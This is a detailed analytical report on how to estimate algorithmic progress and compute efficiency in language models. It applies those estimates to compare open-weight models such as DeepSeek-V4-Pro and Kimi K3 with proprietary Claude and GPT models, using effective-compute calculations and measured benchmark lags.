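Mertens and colleagues do not state whether they used total or active parameters for sparse models. They put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives the same figure (6.0e25) with V3's total parameters, but only 10^24.5 (3.3e24) with its active ones. They evidently used total parameters for V3, which overstates its compute by a factor of 18.

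V3's log-odds on MMLU-Pro are 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B's. With a slope of 0.789, the inflated compute figure explains about 1.5 of that difference, or four fifths. The correct figure explains only 0.47, or a quarter, and better methods and data have to explain the rest. These shares are approximate, because correcting every sparse model would also change the slope. Still, the paper's evidence that compute dominates at the frontier comes from proprietary models of uncertain size, and its best-documented frontier model is evidence against that claim. The same error may partly explain DeepSeek's low multiplier of 2.3.

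The score conversion is just as sensitive to whether one counts active or total parameters. The pretrained V3 scored 64.4 on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.8. After correcting for guessing, the difference in log-odds is 0.52, which corresponds to a factor of 4.6 in effective compute. Counting V3's active parameters, Llama used 11.5 times as much compute, so V3's multiplier over Llama is 4.6 × 11.5, or about 53. With total parameters, the multiplier is 2.9.

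Comparing the two models on pretraining loss, which was nearly equal, gives a multiplier of only about 11, and sparsity accounts for a factor of around 6. Using 53 as the efficiency of DeepSeek's architecture would overstate it by almost a factor of ten.

The data also end in March 2025. They leave out reasoning models because the team had no figures for how much compute those models use to answer. The data therefore miss most of what distinguishes current models such as V4-Pro and K3. The slope might also hold for them, but nobody has tested this.

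### The least compute for a fixed score

In a simpler version of the method, the researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and tracks how little compute later models needed to match it. This requires no regression across all models. Hernandez and Brown used this approach for their comparison with AlexNet.

In data from Mertens and colleagues, the least training compute that any major developer used for a model scoring 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. The data put the last model in that series, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. That figure omits the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia pruned and distilled to make Minitron.

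*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) applied the approach to models from 2023 to 2025. In it, Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For each of several score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and used its slope to calculate the yearly reduction in compute. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

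Scher calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how quickly others can reach a level that someone has already reached. Followers can learn from the first model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how much more capable the best model becomes with a fixed amount of compute.

One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for weak methods. If the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed, an ordinary successor looks like a breakthrough. When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the result.

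Many of the lines have only a few points, so they can still give implausible rates of efficiency improvement. The rate at one score level was 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives another example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an implausible improvement of 5^12, or 240 million-fold, a year, when the difference arose because xAI used more compute than OpenAI did.

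Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. He compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model released 7.5 months later that scored higher with an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so part of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from shifting compute from training to use.

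The choice of accuracy threshold can change the estimated rate of efficiency gains even when the data are good. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute image classifiers needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold reduction a year. For 88 per cent accuracy, near the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about a 250,000-fold reduction a year.

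### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls about threefold a year. Its data end in 2023, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The paper starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumes that each year's improvements act like a constant percentage increase in parameters and in data. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates.

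Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this approach treats all developers in a given year as equally good, although each developer knows something about the quality of its own methods before it decides how large a run to pay for. Suppose the developers with the best methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without more. Models trained on little data then perform almost as well as models trained on a lot, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the calendar year, which makes the estimated rate of progress too high. If the best developers also use the most data, the estimate is too low.

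Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the estimated rate of progress may be too high. The fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues has an exponent for data of about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in experiments that held the method fixed. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the result could be about nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a nearly threefold yearly gain to about 1.1-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho's team attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year could appear as 16.5 or 93 per cent, depending on how developers chose their data.

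The problem affects nearly every estimate based on existing models, including the slope of 0.789. Developer effects reduce it by adjusting for the average quality of each company's methods, but a company can still give more compute to the recipes that did best in its small experiments. The regression would then attribute some of the recipe's advantage to compute, making the slope too steep and the multipliers calculated from it too small.

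A newer estimate avoids relying on one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, by fitting

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and a describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

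To infer compute from capability, they assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) plus a term for recipe quality. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, since models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, the recipe term rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

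The efficiency estimates depend on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly efficiency gain, while Llama 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. This uncertainty also affects comparisons between individual models. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and o3, an earlier reasoning model, has 2.51. If both used the same compute, the difference would imply an efficiency multiplier of 2.3 with the average k, or between 2.0 and 3.2 with the values for single generations.

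The results also differ from those of Mertens and colleagues at the frontier. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better recipes account for slightly more than half of the improvement, whereas in the regression compute explains all of it. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of models. The capability scale includes reasoning models, which improved a lot without a matching increase in training compute, and the last model in the regression is the unusually large GPT-4.5.

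A single scale also hides differences between fields. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the ECI in September 2026, but trailed 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering. If the two had used equal compute, Astra's multiplier over Fable would be above 1 on the general index and below 1 on the software version.

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author on both papers, gave his best guess that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This counts all training compute, including post-training. He says that the evidence is poor and that his guess might change from day to day. One of his checks implies only two- to fivefold a year. It compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same compute but scored much lower on MMLU.

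| Estimate | Models covered | Reduction in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pretraining | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (updated data) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, shared gains only | about 3.5-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for Scher's forecast of 20-fold |
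| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The rates disagree partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pretraining, measured by loss, while the highest includes post-training, distillation and longer reasoning. None of them can be used as the compute-efficiency multiplier between an open-weight model and a proprietary model from the same month, because a yearly rate compares old models with new ones, and both developers may have benefited from the same progress.

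### Gains that grow with compute

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe should be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. Much of the gain could come from better data, and the rest might come from a few old inventions whose benefits increase with scale.

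Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They first measured how much individual changes, such as a different way to encode each token's position, improve compute efficiency in small models. Most cut compute by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, gave a multiplier of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to 76, far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023.

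The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. After subtracting a minimum loss of 1.9, they found that the transformer's loss was proportional to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match the loss of a transformer trained with C. The transformer's compute multiplier is thus proportional to C^0.39, and it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute.

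The advantage grew from 7.9-fold at about 1e15 FLOP to 29-fold at somewhat more than 1e16. Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, the typical budget of notable models in 2023, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. (The figure of more than 20,000 at 1e23 FLOP that Epoch AI discussed comes from an earlier version of the paper.) Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this gain in logarithmic terms. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the correction from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributed 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

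Progress depends on the size of the training run. A developer limited to 1e16 FLOP would have gained a factor of perhaps 20 over the whole period, less than it gained from better chips. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only increased compute, a method that assumes one multiplier for all scales would still have shown progress every year.

The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, which makes it much weaker than the small-scale figures. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, and better settings could reduce the difference. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes dominate held in all these variations, but it assumes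 that the curves stay straight far beyond the data.

Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect in recent models by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change was within the margin of error. All their models came after the switch to the transformer, so this doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but it leaves open whether newer inventions also gain from scale.

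The choice of reference matters even more when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of sparse transformers of increasing size. The compute-efficiency multiplier of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to dense transformers, because the researchers assume a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts. That assumption is probably too cautious, because Tian and colleagues found a larger gain that increased with compute.

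*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show the consequence for forecasts. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but a further improvement to 1,000 has no effect until T also grows. The experiments are too small to support the paper's claim that the usual model has been conclusively shown to be wrong.

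### How much comes from the training algorithm

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) draws on this work to reach a more radical conclusion, that improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018 have probably raised compute efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 to newer ideas such as Muon. He treats better data, longer context and post-training as important but separate.

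Byrnes also doubts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, because he suspects it involves double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers restore it to 60. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who measures raw compute by the FLOP actually performed has already counted it.

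To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. He splits the factor of 600 into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better training algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

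The replies to his post led him to raise his estimate from 3–5× to 10×. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods from DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author answered that the paper covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023, and that they consider Muon, reinforcement learning and long-context methods important. Another commenter argued that post-training should count as efficiency because it lets a small model match a larger one without it. That is true for benchmark scores but, as Byrnes replied, not for the pretraining loss behind the threefold rate.

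The most concrete counterexample was Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that Chinchilla later beat. A commenter found that Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Nothing in Gopher's published algorithm explained the difference. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on far more books, so the example might show the value of data. The scores fit both readings, which is a common problem with inferring compute efficiency from benchmarks.

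Byrnes's limit of 10 looks somewhat low. If sparsity contributes a factor of 6 instead of 2 to 3, as the experiments at equal compute suggest, the gains he lists multiply to about 18. Moonshot also reports a 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 in about a year, though that includes changes to data and retuned settings. But a factor of 18 since 2018 is only about 1.4-fold a year. If Ho's tenfold rate is right, most of it must come from data, distillation, post-training and the growing advantage of large runs.

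## Working a full comparison and checking it against measured capability

Multiplying a model's raw compute by its sparsity multiplier and its overtraining share gives its effective compute in units of dense training. By this calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has slightly more effective compute than Llama 3.1 405B, and Kimi K3 has much less than Anthropic's largest models, if outside guesses about the size of those models are right. K3 performs closer to them on most benchmarks than the calculation implies.

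### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.1 405B

V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7e24 FLOP. The sparsity multiplier is about 6, and between 77 and 91 per cent of the compute remains after the correction for overtraining:

effective compute = 9.7e24 × 6 × (0.77 to 0.91) = 4.5e25 to 5.3e25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so its multiplier is 1. Meta trained it on about twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which reduces its effective compute by 4 per cent, from 3.8e25 to 3.65e25 FLOP. V4-Pro therefore has 1.2 to 1.5 times Llama's effective compute, with a quarter of the raw compute.

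The sparsity multiplier is the least certain number here. Its plausible range is 4 to 14, which gives V4-Pro between 0.9 and 3.1 times Llama's effective compute. The overtraining share chosen changes the result by less than 20 per cent, and counting attention over long texts adds 13 per cent. Raw compute is hardly in doubt because both developers published their parameter and token counts.

The calculation leaves out most of what changed between 2024 and 2026. Muon might add a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, and nobody outside DeepSeek can quantify the effect of its data or post-training. An older pair of models gives an idea of how much these omissions matter. DeepSeek-V3 has about half of Llama's effective compute after the same two corrections, so it should be slightly weaker. But in October 2025 Epoch AI scored it higher on its capability index, the ECI, at 132.3 against 128.1 for Llama.

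The Llama family provides a rough conversion between index points and compute. Llama 3.1 8B scored 118.4 with 1.2e24 FLOP, by Epoch AI's figures, and the 405B model scored 9.6 points more with 32 times as much compute. That is 6.4 points for each tenfold increase. At this rate, V3's lead of 4.3 points corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in compute, whereas sparsity and overtraining predict a factor of 0.5. Everything else in DeepSeek's recipe must account for the remaining factor of about 9.

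Much of that probably comes from post-training. An update to V3 in March 2025 scored 136.2, and the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scored 139.6. R1 therefore scored 7.3 points above the original V3 with about 18 per cent more training compute. Gaining 7.3 points by scaling up Llama's recipe would take 14 times as much compute.

V4-Pro is even further ahead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150. The 1.2- to 1.5-fold advantage in effective compute explains at most one of the 22 points between GPT-5 and Llama. The dense-equivalent figure describes the scale of V4-Pro's pretraining and can't predict its score.

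### Kimi K3 and Anthropic's models

Nesov compared K3 with his guesses for Claude in July 2026, when he still put K3's active parameters at 65 billion. He worked in "effective parameters". If every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A compute multiplier m then has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by √m:

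effective parameters = active parameters × √m

For K3 he used a multiplier of 6, whose square root is 2.45, so 65 billion active parameters became about 160 billion effective ones. He guessed that Opus 4.8 has four to five times as many total as active parameters and Mythos 5 about eight times. His results for those two models imply multipliers of about 2.2 and 3, respectively. The table repeats the calculation with 104 billion active parameters, the count Moonshot later published. The last column is the square of the ratio of effective parameters.

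| Model | Active parameters | Multiplier | Effective parameters | Effective compute relative to K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 6 | 250 billion | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (guess) | 650 billion | 2.2 | 960 billion | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (guess) | 1.3 trillion | 3 | 2.2 trillion | 80 |

With Nesov's original 65 billion, the last column would be 36 for Opus and almost 200 for Mythos, so replacing that figure with a published number more than halved both gaps.

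Effective parameters are useful only for ranking models. K3 is not equivalent to a dense model with 250 billion parameters. Dense models do best with far fewer tokens per parameter, so one with the same effective compute would be larger.

The assumption of equal tokens per parameter also understates K3's compute. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the ratio behind Nesov's guesses for Claude, K3 would have trained on 12.5 trillion tokens with 7.8e24 FLOP. Its actual compute was more likely 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP. Comparing FLOP instead of parameters corrects for this. With a raw compute of 2e25 FLOP, a multiplier of 6 and an overtraining share of 0.92, K3 has an effective compute of 1.1e26 FLOP. Nesov's raw figures give 6.6e26 for Opus (3e26 × 2.2) and 3.9e27 for Mythos (1.3e27 × 3). The gap then shrinks to a factor of about 6 for Opus and 35 for Mythos.

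The second pair of numbers is better because it uses more of what is known about K3, though its token count is still a guess. Across both methods, Opus 4.8 would have 6 to 15 times K3's effective compute, and Mythos 5 would have 35 to 80 times.

A common mistake is to apply the sparsity multiplier only to the open-weight model. K3's 1.1e26 is in dense-equivalent FLOP, while Nesov's 3e26 for Opus is in raw FLOP. Dividing Opus's figure by K3's gives a gap of 2.7x, which would be right only if Opus were dense. Proprietary developers have known about mixture-of-experts for years and have strong reasons to use it. If Opus were as sparse as K3, the gap would be 16x.

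### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time in the comparison with Opus 4.8, starting from the central ratio of 6.

| Input | Values tried | Opus's effective compute ÷ K3's |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute of Opus | 1e25 to 5e26 FLOP | 0.2 to 10 |
| Sparsity multiplier of Opus | 1 to 6 | 2.7 to 16 |
| Other recipe gains | K3 2.5 times better to Opus 2.5 times better | 2.4 to 15 |
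| Sparsity multiplier of K3 | 14 to 4 | 2.6 to 9 |
| Raw compute of K3 | 3e25 to 1e25 FLOP | 4.3 to 11 |
| Overtraining share of K3 | 1.00 to 0.86 | 5.5 to 6.4 |

Uncertainty about Opus's raw compute changes the answer by a factor of 50, more than uncertainty about all the inputs for K3 combined. At the low end, K3 would have five times as much effective compute as Opus. Outsiders can't rule out this extreme case.

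The row for other recipe gains is a placeholder. Moonshot reports that K3's recipe is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, but Anthropic publishes nothing comparable and may have found the same improvements earlier, or better ones. The central estimate sets this factor to 1, which amounts to assuming that both developers are equally good at everything except sparsity.

The inputs aren't independent either. A multiplier of 14 for K3 comes from a formula in which sparsity helps more as compute grows. The same formula would raise the multiplier for Opus, so the ratio would fall by less than the table shows.

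More experiments on sparsity would therefore do little to settle the comparison with Opus, though they would help with Llama.

### Measured lags

Benchmarks can be used to check the comparison without guessing model size. The usual measure is how long ago a proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on the ECI and an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

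The lag of open-weight models grows daily until someone releases a better one, so the date of measurement matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps scores comparable over time. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had surpassed K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

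The choice of index matters more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis from the week of K3's announcement, gives K3 a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The score lies between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing smooth trend lines through the American and Chinese models gives a lag of 6.1 months. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the first method gives 1.2 to 1.6 months and the second gives 2.9 months.

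According to scaling01, agent tests and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. The ECI relies less on hand-picked weights and includes FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro gives a much longer lag. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw any results. Two of the benchmarks contain material that DeepSeek is unlikely to have had. CAISI combined the results with a method like the one behind the ECI, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 12 times V4-Pro's. V4-Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight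 months earlier.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4-Pro level with models about two months old. DeepSeek more modestly estimated that the model was three to six months behind on reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity capabilities of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched those from five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten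 months.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same network but still trailed the best American models by a wide margin. In a joint test by the two governments' institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average.

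The cybersecurity gap had not closed by autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | best at each date | 4 months |
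| ECI, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| Intelligence Index, July 2026 (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 2.9 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| Five fields, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
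| Artificial Analysis, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 months |

It is harder to establish whether the gap is shrinking. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the Intelligence Index trend and projected, partly in jest, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Dborin had also repeated the analysis on each of 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using a single set of benchmarks for all years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

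### Converting a lag into a compute factor

If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a lag of t months corresponds to a gap of

compute factor = g^(t/12)

The value of g is an assumption. Suppose the raw compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, as the older estimate for pretraining implies, g is 12. If efficiency improves tenfold, which was Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, g is 40.

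| Lag | g = 4 (no efficiency gains) | g = 12 | g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 5.2 | 12 |

The formula also gives the expected lag for a given compute gap. With g between 12 and 40, K3 should lag Opus 4.8 by 6 to 13 months, based on a 6- to 15-fold gap, and Mythos 5 by 12 to 21 months, based on a 35- to 80-fold gap.

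Smooth growth describes any one company poorly. According to Nesov, Anthropic used one pretrained model from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, then moved to a run with four times the compute. While a company keeps the same pretrained model, the lag in months reflects post-training improvements, so the compute factor calculated from it has little to do with pretraining.

Converting the gap in points gives a much larger compute factor than converting the lag in months. At the Llama models' rate of 6.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points corresponds to a factor of 18, while its average lag of four months corresponds to 2.3 to 3.4. The two conversions would agree only if effective compute at the frontier had grown more than 5,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe of pretraining. More likely, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have raised scores much faster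 than additional pretraining would have, so the Llama rate no longer applies. The lag in months is the safer starting point because it doesn't depend on how the index spaces its points.

### Why the measured gap is smaller than the calculated one

K3's preliminary ECI score is 155.5, less than a point below the 156.2 that Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.7, even though the calculation gives Opus 6 to 15 times as much effective compute. According to Nesov, Opus 4.7 has the same pretrained model as Opus 4.8. The discrepancy is similar for the largest models. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's largest model, at about 161, and an ECI lag of four to six months is much shorter than the 12 to 21 months that the guesses for Mythos 5 imply.

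An older pair of models fits the calculation somewhat better. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5 at 5.8e24 FLOP with a score of 148.2, and GPT-5 at a speculative 6.6e25 FLOP with a score of 150.0. Correcting for sparsity and overtraining gives K2.5 an effective compute of 2.6e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP. GPT-5 would have 2 to 2.5 times as much if it were dense, and 6 to 8 times as much with a multiplier of 3. K2.5 came out almost six months later, which corresponds to a factor of 3 to 6. The result is compatible with the calculation, but almost any result would be, given the uncertainty about GPT-5.

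The simplest explanation for the mismatch with Opus is that Nesov's guess of 3 trillion total parameters is too high. The chief executive of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has said that Opus and GPT models are similar in size to his company's model, which has 1.5 trillion. scaling01 thinks he meant Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Halving the size at the same sparsity and tokens per parameter reduces compute to a quarter, so the gap to K3 would fall from 6–15 times to 1.5–4 times, removing most of the mismatch.

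The same explanation doesn't work for Mythos. According to a rumour mentioned by scaling01, it has 10 trillion total parameters. If it has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, 1.25 trillion are active, which is almost exactly Nesov's guess. The rumour is weak evidence, but it suggests a large gap in pretraining compute.

#### Pretraining and post-training

Post-training can narrow the gap between two models' scores without changing the difference between their pretraining runs. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index while using the same pretrained base as K3, although Moonshot also replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones.

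One way to reduce the influence of post-training is to make the model answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, so it can't benefit from having learned to work through long solutions. The difficulty of the problems it can solve then depends mainly on what it can compute in a single pass through the network. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used such results to place K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025). After allowing for some other advantages of K3, he estimated that its pretraining was about eight months behind.

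Eight months corresponds to a factor of 5 to 12, which overlaps with the calculated gap of 6 to 15 between K3 and Opus 4.8. This is the best evidence that the calculation is roughly right about pretraining and that K3's post-training hides part of the gap. But the evidence comes from only one kind of test, and skill at mental arithmetic may depend on the training text as well as on scale.

Greenblatt's result also counts against Nesov's assumption that Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 share a pretrained model. If they did, they should do about equally well without written reasoning, unless post-training improves this ability too. A clear difference between them suggests Anthropic pretrained a new model, or continued training the old one, during 2025.

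Any distillation from proprietary models would also have hidden part of the gap, because a student model can learn how its teacher works through problems without matching the teacher's pretraining.

#### Benchmarks that favour open-weight models

CAISI's results suggest that popular benchmarks understate the gap. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4-Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, V4-Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

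GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, while Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A developer can produce this pattern without cheating, by training on many tasks that resemble the public tests. The model then becomes good at those tasks and improves less elsewhere. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that this happened with K3 and sees signs of it in the model's brittleness. He co-founded Anthropic, which directly competes with K3's developer, but CAISI's private tests of other Chinese models support his general point.

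Moonshot's own selection of tests also favoured K3. It reported results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them testing vision or work as an agent. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that none of the benchmarks tested long texts, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes the model's uneven performance. K3 ranked first in web-page design by human preference, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5, but solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

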